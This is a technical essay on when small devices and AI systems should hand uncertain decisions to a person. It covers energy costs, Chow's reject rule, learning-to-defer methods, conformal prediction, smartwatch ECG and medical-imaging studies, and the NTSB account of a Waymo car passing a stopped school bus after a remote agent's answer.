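| Reply | One request | Energy per decision at 80% coverage |
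|---|---|---|
| Server after 0.1 s, chip awake | 3.9 mJ | 8.2 mJ |
| Person after 10 s, chip asleep | 2.4 mJ | 7.9 mJ |
| Person after 60 s, chip asleep | 7.4 mJ | 8.9 mJ |
| Person after 10 s, chip awake | 251 mJ | 58 mJ |

These totals combine measurements from different devices and leave out the energy used by the camera, the lamp and connection setup. They still show why the energy figures for hierarchical inference, where the device sends cases it is unsure about to a server, can't be applied directly to devices that ask a person. A server can reply in a fraction of a second, so the device may use little energy even if it stays awake. The same program waiting for a person could use seven times as much energy per decision.

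The energy used per inference is uncertain. For the speech network on the smaller board, a draw of 25 milliwatts for 161 milliseconds gives 4.0 millijoules, but the measurements in TCUQ give 3.1 millijoules and those in SNAP-UQ give 6.0. The energy and delay figures in SNAP-UQ also imply that both boards draw about 33 to 42 milliwatts, although one normally draws eleven times as much power as the other.

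If the chip sleeps while it waits, a request uses 2.4 millijoules, a third of the energy needed to run the network once. A five-member ensemble would add 29 millijoules to every decision, twelve times the energy needed to ask about every part. Saving energy is therefore a poor reason to compute an energy-intensive uncertainty score for small pictures. The better reason is that a good score saves the operator's time.

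### Whether asking allows a smaller network

Schöning and Westerkamp expect a lighter network and a person to work well together. One can test this by working out how often the lighter network would have to ask for help in order to match a large network's error rate.

Ghanathe and Wilton trained four versions of a network that classifies photographs, with one to four stacks (groups of layers). The four-stack version misclassified 11% of photographs. For each smaller version, the table below shows the share of photographs the device must hand to a person to match that error rate, counting the person's mistakes.

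| Stacks | Weights | Errors in 100 without asking | Asks if the person is always right | Asks if the person is right 90% of the time | Asks if the person is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 28 | 25% | 35% | can't reach 11 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 22 | 17% | 22% | can't reach 11 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 13 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 308,000 | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The error rates are measured, but the shares are estimates. They are based on an assumed AUROC of 0.85, close to the measured values for photographs, and on assumed bell-shaped scores with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The weight counts are based on the assumption that each stack has twice as many channels as the one before, as is usual in this design. The count for three stacks agrees with the 79 kilobytes that a second copy took up.

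By this estimate, asking a person about 3 photographs in 100 makes up for removing the fourth stack. At one byte per weight, the three-stack network fits into the smaller board's 256 kilobytes, but the four-stack network does not. With a person's help, the smaller board should therefore be able to match the results of a network too large for it to run.

Going further soon requires many more requests. With two stacks and an operator who is right 90% of the time, the device asks about more than a fifth of the photographs. If the operator is right only 80% of the time, no threshold works, because each extra request adds some of the operator's mistakes along with the corrections. A better uncertainty score helps a little. With an operator who is always right, raising the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90 would cut the two-stack network's requests from 17% to 14% of the photographs.

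Removing the fourth stack saves much more storage than energy. It cuts three quarters of the weights but less than a quarter of the calculations, because the later stacks work on smaller versions of the picture. On the smaller board, the energy saving would be about 2 millijoules per photograph if the larger network could run there. Asking a person about 3% of the photographs uses less than 0.1 millijoules per photograph if the chip sleeps during the wait. If the chip stays awake for ten seconds each time, asking uses about 7.5 millijoules per photograph, which is more than removing the stack saves.

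The estimate also assumes clear photographs. On distorted ones, all four versions were right only 20 to 27% of the time, so a device of any size would have to pass most of them to a person. The smaller networks' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better, with a calibration error of 25 to 28%, against 43% for the largest. In fog, average confidence fell by 30% for the one-stack network and 11% for the four-stack network. With random noise, it fell less for the one-stack network, by 7% against 13%, so a smaller network can't be relied on to ask more readily when the pictures get worse.

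## When the network should hand over

The parts camera hands the decision to the operator whenever its uncertainty score is above 0.10, but nothing so far justifies that threshold. A factory can calculate the right one from the cost of an error, the cost of asking the operator and how often the operator is wrong.

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, laid the groundwork for machines that read printed characters, including characters too worn or smudged to recognise. Chow assigned a penalty to each possible outcome, including rejecting a character, and chose the action with the lowest expected penalty. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this penalty-based model to a later paper, Chow (1970), in which Chow also worked out how errors fall as rejections rise.

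### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and a request cost d, in the same unit. If the device acts on the network's most likely label, the expected cost is the chance that this label is wrong, 1 − p_max(x). If it asks, it pays d, and the person may still be wrong with probability h(x). The device should therefore ask when

1 − p_max(x) > d + h(x)

Chow's original rule has no h(x). A rejection costs d, whatever happens to the rejected character afterwards.

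Suppose a wrongly sorted part costs the factory 50 cents and an operator's answer costs 2 cents in wages, so d = 0.04. The operator errs on 10% of the parts they receive, so the threshold is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. For the part with a confidence of 0.66, acting costs 17 cents on average and asking costs 7 cents, so the camera should ask. At a confidence of 0.88, acting costs 6 cents on average, so the camera should sort the part itself. Under Chow's original rule, the threshold would be 0.04 and the camera would ask about both parts. With this operator, the camera's actual threshold of 0.10 is right only if asking costs nothing in wages.

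The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a nut in the bolt bin jams an assembly machine and costs 20 times as much as any other mistake. If the network gives a part a probability of 0.97 for "bolt" and 0.03 for "nut", the expected cost of answering "bolt" is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. The camera should ask despite its 97% confidence if the combined cost of the request and the operator's mistakes is less than 0.6.

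If the operator has time for only 200 parts in 1,000, the factory can choose the threshold that produces 200 requests. Chow's 1957 paper also covers this version, where the aim is to minimise errors for a given rejection rate. If the operator is equally accurate on all parts, this version only requires the network to rank its answers correctly by how likely they are to be right. The version with costs requires calibrated probabilities, because it treats 1 − p_max(x) as the real chance of an error.

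*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A camera that is overconfident about washers but not bolts could then ask a person more readily about parts it classifies as washers.

### The error rate of the whole system

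The network and the person together make this many errors:

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × person's error on the cases handed over

Suppose a network would get 8% of cases wrong if it handled them all. Instead, it keeps 85% of the cases and gets 3% of those wrong, while a person handles the rest and gets 10% of them wrong.

0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0255 + 0.0150 = 0.0405

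The total error falls from 8% to 4.05%. To find out how bad the person could be before asking did harm, one needs the network's own error rate on the cases it hands over:

(0.08 − 0.0255) / 0.15 = 0.363

The network would have got 36.3% of these cases wrong. If a person gets 40% of them wrong, the total error rate is 8.55%, which is worse than the network alone.

Handing cases to a person can also lower the total error even when the device hands over too many. Suppose the device hands over 15 cases in every 100, including 5 on which the network errs 69% of the time and 10 on which it errs 20% of the time. A person who errs on 30% of both kinds brings the total error to 7.05%, but it would be 6.05% if the network kept the 10 easier cases. The person therefore has to err less often than the network on the cases just above the threshold, not only on average over all the cases handed over.

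If the network's probabilities are calibrated, its error rate on cases at the threshold equals the threshold. If the parts camera lowered its threshold slightly from 0.10 and asked an operator about 10 more parts, it would avoid one network error on average. An operator who gets 10% of those parts wrong would add one error back on average.

### Taking account of the person's strengths

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes learning to defer, a method that trains the rule for handing over on both the correct answers and the person's past answers. For example, a network that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, may be unsure about melanomas without pigment. A fixed uncertainty threshold would send these cases to the doctor. With learning to defer, the network would answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

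For each training case i, let s be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if the network answers. Training minimises the total

sum over all cases of (1 − sᵢ) × (network's loss)ᵢ + sᵢ × ((person's loss)ᵢ + γ)

where γ is a charge for each request and plays the part of d. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the second bracket becomes a constant and the formula turns into the ordinary reject option. Madras and colleagues use this to prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. A fixed threshold is therefore fine for an operator who is equally good at bolts, nuts and washers.

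The simplest approach is to keep the trained network unchanged and search for the thresholds that give the best combined result from the network and the person. These thresholds apply only to the network's output, so they can't separate two kinds of case if the network is equally unsure about both but the person is better at one than the other. To separate them, the developer has to train a second output that takes the case itself as input.

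Madras and colleagues tested both approaches on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had no real human decisions to learn from, so they simulated the person with another classifier trained on extra information. In one test, they reversed 30% of the simulated person's answers for one group, either younger defendants or male patients. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the network, but the best learned rules still did better than either one alone. These rules handed over more cases from the group that the simulated person judged reliably, and did so much more than an ordinary reject option did.

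### "Ask" as an extra answer

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, but a small step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the error count can't guide the adjustments. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the count with a surrogate loss, a smooth penalty that, when minimized, leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of errors.

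Their network has one extra output for handing over. The parts camera would have four outputs, "bolt", "nut", "washer" and "ask", which softmax turns into four values q that sum to 1. For a training picture with the right label y and the operator's answer m, the penalty is

−ln q(y) − [m = y] × ln q(ask)

The square bracket is 1 if the operator was right and 0 if not. Training on a picture therefore always raises the score of the right label, but it raises the score of "ask" only if the operator labelled that picture correctly.

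At the minimum, the outputs depend on the true probability p of each label and the chance a that the operator is right about such a picture:

q(label) = p(label) / (1 + a), and q(ask) = a / (1 + a)

Take a greasy part that is a nut with probability 0.6, a bolt with 0.3 and a washer with 0.1.

| Output | Operator right on 90% of such parts | Operator right on 50% of such parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nut | 0.32 | 0.40 |
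| Bolt | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Washer | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ask | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The camera chooses the option with the largest output, so it asks the better operator if that operator is available and answers "nut" itself if only the worse one is. This is Chow's rule with h(x) = 1 − a and no penalty for asking.

The method suits small devices because it hardly enlarges the network. If 64 numbers enter the final layer, the extra output needs 65 weights. The training data takes more work, because someone has to collect the operator's answers to a large number of pictures.

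#### Comparing two confidences instead

An alternative is to train the network as usual, train a second one to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two networks' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this gives the right decisions with unlimited data and large enough networks. With limited data, training two networks is wasteful. In a test with 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy, while comparing confidence reached 62.3%.

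A network trained separately also uses capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of data that a simple linear model couldn't classify well at the same time, with an expert who was good at one of them. A model that concentrated on the other group beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 percentage points, but only when they stopped penalising it for wrong labels on examples the expert got right. With the plain penalty above, the advantage disappeared. The effect should matter most for very small networks, which have no capacity to spare.

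They also simulated a person using real people's answers to small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they drew one of about fifty answers at random, and the simulated person was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | System accuracy | Sent to the person | Network's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% | 99.2% |
| Comparing two confidences | 95.1% | 21% | 96.1% |

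Joint training avoided more errors than comparing confidences, but it asked more than twice as often, making about 23 extra requests for each additional error avoided. At the factory's prices, those requests cost 46 cents in wages and prevent a 50-cent mistake. If an answer cost 3 cents instead of 2, comparing confidences would be the better method. Mozannar and Sontag's loss can include a cost for each request, but they left it out of this test.

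The system-error formula also gives the person's accuracy on the photographs they received, which was about 93% with joint training and 91% with the other method. Both are below the person's average of 95.2%, so the photographs that were hard for the network were somewhat harder for people too.

A system that combines a network with a person can be less fair than either alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the network and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.45 for the system that chose between them by comparing their confidences.

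*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, in theory, minimising a penalty of this kind might not find the perfect way to divide cases between the network and the expert, even if a network of the chosen size could represent it. The proof that the penalty leads to the right decisions assumes that the network can represent any rule, which is least realistic on a microcontroller.

### People who get tired

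A handover rule trained on an operator's morning answers may be wrong by the afternoon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

The method makes h depend on time as well as on the case. One version has a separate "ask" output for each position in a session, for example 50 outputs for 50 pictures. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. This network also receives the result of the last checked answer, so it can react if the person is having an unusually bad day.

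They tested both on photographs in ten categories, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the ups and downs of three real annotators.

| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output per position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

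Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern, since removing the feedback reduced it by at most 0.4 percentage points. A factory might therefore get much of the benefit from a small table of the operator's error rate at each hour of the shift. Feedback helped more when the person's accuracy dropped in a way that training hadn't included.

Mou and colleagues also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers in their original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, but the last is too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers. In a test on chest X-rays, their method raised the average AUROC for 14 findings from 0.79 to 0.84. They exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital could be smaller.

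This kind of system hands over fewer cases when the person is tired, even though the network is no better at them than before. If the network's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong, the person loses oversight when nobody else is checking. If the device stops asking altogether, it gets no feedback and can't detect when the person has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional request to check. Giving the person a break would also help.

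Answering requests also tires the operator. Mou and colleagues describe other work from 2026 that models a person's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled. In such a model, each request makes the person's next answers slightly less accurate. If a device sent the operator many easy parts in the morning, the operator would be less accurate when a difficult batch arrived in the afternoon.

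### A new operator with few recorded answers

Collecting thousands of answers from every operator is impractical. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train one model for a whole group. The model takes a small set of a person's past answers along with the correct ones, summarises them as a list of numbers, and predicts whether that person would be right about a new picture. These predictions fill in the missing training data. When a new operator starts, the device needs only a small set of their answers to adjust when it asks them for help.

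On photographs in ten categories, the network alone was right 76.3% of the time and the simulated experts about 80%. With 100 recorded answers per expert, the combined system reached about 89%. However, each expert was unrealistically consistent, always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such consistency, and that a few erratic answers in a small set can make it perform much worse.

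They also varied how many of the ten categories the experts knew. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the network alone.

| Categories known | Best method for groups | One rule for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 | −11.8 |
| 5 | +4.9 | −3.8 |
| 8 | +12.9 | +9.3 |

With the weakest experts, every method did worse than the network on its own. A perfect rule would never do worse, because it would stop asking about the categories that the expert didn't know. A learned rule can keep asking about them, so a developer should compare the system with the network alone before installing it.

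### Why more experts can weaken the network

When several experts are available, the device also has to choose which one to ask. The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's method adds an "ask" output for each expert. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that this can make the network itself worse.

When the penalty is at its minimum, each label's output is its true probability divided by the sum of 1 and all the experts' accuracies. For the greasy part and one operator who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.32 for "nut" and 0.16 for "bolt". With ten such operators, the divisor is 10, and the outputs shrink to 0.06 and 0.03. The right label still has the higher output, but by 0.03 instead of 0.16, and a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong.

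Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with MobileNet-v2 and a growing number of simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time about its own five breeds, 75% of the time about other dogs, and no better than chance about anything else. Each added expert made the group more capable, but the network's accuracy fell, and the whole system's accuracy fell with it.

For each training picture, their remedy counts only the expert the network currently rates highest among those who labelled the picture correctly. The divisor then stays at 2 or below, however many experts there are.

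Liu and colleagues add that including a cost for requests in the penalty can weaken the network similarly, even with a single expert. One existing remedy is to apply the cost after training. For the parts camera, this could mean training an ordinary network, estimating the operator's error rate for each type of part, and then using Chow's rule.

### Limits on the network's error rate

A rule can work well on average and still let through too many errors on a particular device. Methods with statistical guarantees address this by testing thresholds on labelled cases not used in training.

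Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained network and look for a threshold that keeps the selective risk, the error rate on the pictures the network answers, below a chosen limit. If the true error rate at some threshold were b, the network would answer n labelled pictures without an error with probability (1 − b)^n. For b = 2%, this probability falls below 5% once n reaches 149. If the developer fixed the threshold in advance, 149 answers without an error are therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 2%.

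If the developer tries many thresholds on the same pictures, one may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide the permitted chance of a false claim among the tries. Their search repeatedly halves the range, which takes about ten tries for 1,000 pictures, so the 0.1% they allow in total becomes 0.01% per try. To claim an error rate of at most 2%, the developer then needs 456 answers without an error.

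In the worked example, though, the network could meet a 3% limit on errors in its own answers even if the person got 40% of the remaining cases wrong, which would raise the system's overall error rate above the network's original rate.

### Prediction sets and a robot that asks

Instead of limiting the errors among single answers, a device can produce a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The usual method is called conformal prediction. For a probability of 90%, it could work like this with 19 labelled pictures:

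1. For each picture, calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label.
2. Sort the 19 results and take the 18th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new part, list every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.80, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

The part that scored 0.66 for "bolt", 0.24 for "nut" and 0.10 for "washer" gets the set "bolt or nut", so the camera asks a person. A part that scored 0.97 for "bolt" gets the set "bolt", so the camera sorts it.

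If the new picture and the 19 old ones all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set includes the right label whenever the rank is 18 or lower, which happens in 18 of 20 cases, or 90%. In general, with n old pictures and a permitted miss rate of ε, the limit is the result with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The network's probabilities needn't be calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets and more requests.

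The 90% applies to all parts together, so accuracy may be lower on the parts that the camera sorts alone. Suppose 70 of 100 parts get a single label and 30 get two. If all 10 misses fall among the 70, the camera mislabels about 14% of the parts it sorts alone. To limit that error rate, a developer needs a bound on selective risk instead.

KnowNo, a robot planner that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses prediction sets to decide when to ask. For example, someone might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and the robot keeps the actions that pass the conformal limit. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

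Here the 90% covers the whole system, assuming the person always picks the right action when it is on the list. In the example with 100 parts, an operator who is wrong on 10% of the 30 requests could add as many as 3 errors to the 10 misses. A task with five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time if the errors were independent, so KnowNo sets its limit on whole tasks instead of single steps.

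### Testing several requirements at once

Farzaneh and Simeone chose their two thresholds with Learn-Then-Test, a method that can guarantee a minimum success rate and a limit on requests at the same time. For each pair of thresholds, the method calculates one p-value per requirement, which is the probability of seeing results at least as good as the observed ones if the pair broke that requirement. A pair passes only if the larger of its two p-values is small enough.

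In the programming test, Farzaneh and Simeone tried 45 pairs, required a success rate of 69%, and allowed a 10% chance of approving a bad pair. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% by 45, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.22%. With 154 calibration problems, a pair has to solve at least 123 (80%) to be approved, compared with 115 (75%) if it were the only pair tested and had been chosen in advance.

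This makes their programming result puzzling. The pairs they selected solved 71.4% of the test problems on average, and a pair with that success rate would solve 123 of 154 only about 1% of the time. Under their procedure, the test should usually have approved no pair, and the device should have fallen back on full reasoning without making any requests. The 71.4% exceeds the 69% they required, but the calibration set is hardly large enough to support a guarantee. A developer with a small set of labelled cases would do better to test three or four thresholds than 45.

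### How distribution shift breaks each guarantee

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit, prediction sets and Learn-Then-Test are reliable only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

The network can exceed a limit on selective risk even if it performs as well as before on every kind of part. Suppose the camera is wrong on 1% of the clean parts it accepts and 30% of the greasy ones. If 5% of accepted parts are greasy, the selective risk is 2.45%. If a new supplier raises that share to 30%, the risk rises to 9.7%.

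Prediction sets fail when the right label gets a lower probability than it did during calibration. If a new lamp pushes a quarter of the parts past the limit of 0.80, the sets miss the right label 25% of the time instead of 10%. The camera might not ask more often, because a confidently wrong network still produces a set with one label. For a coin, every set is wrong because "coin" isn't among the labels. KnowNo has the same problem if the right action is missing from the language model's list, although the robot can offer "none of these" as an option.

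With Learn-Then-Test, harder tasks can push the success rate below the guaranteed minimum, and the number of requests may also exceed the guaranteed maximum because the device is unsure more often. A 70% limit on requests then doesn't help in planning how many people or servers are needed to answer them.

Learning to defer is also vulnerable to changes in the person. If a colleague who is good at washers and bad at nuts takes over the tablet, the camera keeps sending the parts that suited the previous operator. A detector for unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm because the pictures look the same as before.

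A developer can renew a limit on selective risk by repeating the calibration with recent cases, which can come from random checks of accepted parts. At a fixed threshold, a 2% limit requires 149 answers from the operator with no errors found. If the operator checks one accepted part in ten, collecting these answers takes about 1,500 accepted parts. If the checks find an error, the developer needs more answers.

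## Whether the person who is asked answers better

The calculations for the parts camera have mostly assumed that the operator gets 90% of the handed-over parts right. To find the real figure, a factory would need to test the operator on the parts that the camera hands over, because accuracy on ordinary parts can be higher. Suppose the operator labels 1,000 parts straight from the belt and makes 20 mistakes, an accuracy of 98%. If 4 of the mistakes are among the 800 parts that the camera would have sorted itself and 16 are among the 200 that it would have handed over, the operator's accuracy on the handed-over parts is 92%.

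The gap between the person's accuracy and the network's depends on why the network was unsure. Grease on a part may confuse only the network, but a blurred image hides the part from the operator too. Some devices also hand over easy cases because the manufacturer set a cautious rule.

### Heart tracings that watches left unclassified

Some smartwatches can record a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A program labels each tracing as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) or inconclusive. A doctor then has to read the inconclusive tracings.

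*Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), the BASEL Wearable Study, tested five devices on 201 hospital patients. The devices left 17% to 26% of tracings unclassified. Two cardiologists independently read every tracing and could determine the rhythm in 99% of the unclassified ones, according to Healio's *Manual review necessary to rule out AF in one-fourth of smartwatch ECG* (2023).

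That 99%, or 955 of 969 tracings, is doubtful. The five devices recorded only about 1,005 tracings, of which about 213 were unclassified, so the 969 must include most of the tracings that the devices did classify. If all 14 failures were among the unclassified tracings, the cardiologists could read about 93% of those. They may also have misread some of the tracings counted as "determined".

A follow-up from the same hospital allows a better estimate. In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* (2023), Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues compared readings of 824 tracings from four devices with a full hospital ECG, which records the heart from twelve angles instead of one. Two cardiologists read each tracing, and a third settled disagreements. The cardiologists recognised atrial fibrillation in 98% of the tracings that had it and correctly ruled it out in 97%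 of the others, which works out to about 22 errors. Even if all 22 were among the 133 tracings that the devices left unclassified, the cardiologists would still have read 83% of those correctly.

They did so well partly because many of the 133 weren't hard to read. The manufacturers' programs don't classify tracings with a heart rate below 50 beats per minute or above a limit between 100 and 150, and about a quarter of the unclassified tracings had such a rate. Interference affected 43%. All four devices failed in only one case, so recording again with a different device would usually have given an answer without a doctor.

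Weidlich and colleagues also ran a newer program on the same tracings, and it left only 10 unclassified. The table gives the estimated total errors if cardiologists read the tracings that each program left unclassified. The ranges allow for anything from no mistakes by the cardiologists on those tracings to the most they could have made.

| Arrangement | Tracings read by cardiologists | Errors in 824 tracings |
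|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' programs, cardiologists read the rest | 133 | about 34 to 56 |
| Newer program, cardiologists read the rest | 10 | about 48 to 58 |
| Cardiologists read everything | 824 | about 22 |

If the cardiologists made no mistakes on the unclassified tracings, having them read 133 instead of 10 would prevent about 14 errors. A better network can therefore replace much of the doctors' work with a modest loss of accuracy. At least one of the researchers worked for PulseAI, the company that makes the newer program, so an independent test would be useful.

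The 10 remaining tracings were hard for people too, and the first two cardiologists disagreed on 3 of them. This is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because the easy cases are the first ones a network stops asking about as it improves. The same person may therefore become much less useful to the network over time.

A smaller study directly measured accuracy on unclassified recordings. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* summarises this test of the Kardia Band, an ECG sensor attached to an Apple Watch, which couldn't read 57 of 169 recordings. Among those 57, heart-rhythm specialists recognised every case of atrial fibrillation but wrongly reported it in 20% of the recordings without it. The false-alarm rate was 17% when physicians reviewed the band's recordings more generally. For these specialists, the recordings the device couldn't read were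 hardly more difficult than the rest.

### The same tracings, read by other people

Specialists at a university hospital are unusually good at reading ECGs. In *Accuracy in detecting atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs* (2023), Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues asked 450 doctors and medical students to classify up to 50 smartwatch ECGs online. The ECGs came from ten patients, five of whom had atrial fibrillation.

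| Readers | Median accuracy | Atrial fibrillation recognised | Normal rhythm recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 81% | 72% | 92% |
| Hospital residents | 80% | 68% | 86% |
| Students, years 4 to 6 | 60% | 54% | 65% |
| Students, years 1 to 3 | 50% | 44% | 58% |

The devices' own programs scored between 50% and 70% on these tracings. The younger students scored 50%, the same as answering "atrial fibrillation" every time would have, so sending them a watch's doubtful tracings would not make the answers more accurate.

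Even the cardiologists recognised only 72% of atrial fibrillation in this study, against 98% in the other. They read the tracings alone, on whatever phone or computer they had, and the scoring counted "inconclusive" as wrong. The choice of ten patients also matters, because participants got the easiest tracing right 97% of the time and the hardest only 10%. A majority vote among more people would almost certainly get that hardest tracing wrong.

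### Tests on medical images

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, learns when to use a network's reading of a medical image and when to use the doctors' reading instead. It needs past cases that include the network's confidence, the doctors' decision and the true diagnosis, which it uses to find the confidence levels at which the doctors were more reliable.

In British breast screening, two readers examine each case, and the service has a procedure for settling disagreements. Compared with this process, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. Hard cases here go to a small team, which is a much better fallback than a single operator.

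*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. The network was better at early scarring, and radiologists were better at cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Letting a decision model choose between them reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92%.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, compares a chest X-ray program with one emergency physician. It reports that at least one of them found 90% of abnormalities, but only 45% were found by both. Counting an alarm from either as a positive result caught the 90%, but lowered the share of healthy findings correctly cleared from 97% with the program alone to 90%.

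Those combinations were simulations of independent decisions. Google DeepMind also describes CoDoC's setting as hypothetical. Doctors who normally read every image may perform differently when a device sends them only some, so results like these show how useful the doctors' answers could be if the selection didn't affect their performance.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

Experiments with real combinations of people and AI are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They measured the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

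On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). When the person was the better partner, adding the AI improved results by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person worsened them by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

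This is weak evidence against AI-in-the-loop inference because in more than 95% of the systems a person was in charge, making the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their effect size was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a clear loss or a large gain.

A weak helper can still offer little on the hotel reviews. If people are equally accurate on every kind of review and asking carries no penalty, Chow's rule has the network ask only when its confidence is below 55%. Confidence never falls below 50% when there are two possible answers, so almost no reviews would be worth asking about. For the birds, the limit would be 81%.

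### The school bus in Austin

Driverless cars also ask people for help. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such request in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

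An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person advises the car from a distance but does not steer it. Another car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

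The car had already correctly stopped. The order of events suggests that it moved off because of the answer. If so, asking turned a correct action into an illegal one. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. It also omits why the agent said "No", what the agent could see, and how long the answer took.

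#### Why the car could not catch the mistake

In February and March 2026, driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance. The truck company Aurora wrote that its system would not accept an unsafe recommendation (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo wrote that its cars can reject suggestions and are designed to refuse unsafe paths. Zoox promised that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, reports that all seven companies gave such assurances, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on them.

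The assurances are most believable when an agent suggests a path. If the agent proposes a route around a parked van and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. An answer to a factual question is harder to check. The car asked because it couldn't tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the agent's "No".

It could still have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

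0.60 × 0.02 / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) = 0.03

If illegally passing a bus is a hundred times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, a 3% chance that passing is illegal is too high, and the car should keep waiting. A second "No" from another agent would lower the chance to about 0.06%, but only if the agents' mistakes are independent. Two agents looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

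#### What investigators have found since

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026 and called it preliminary and subject to change. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause yet.

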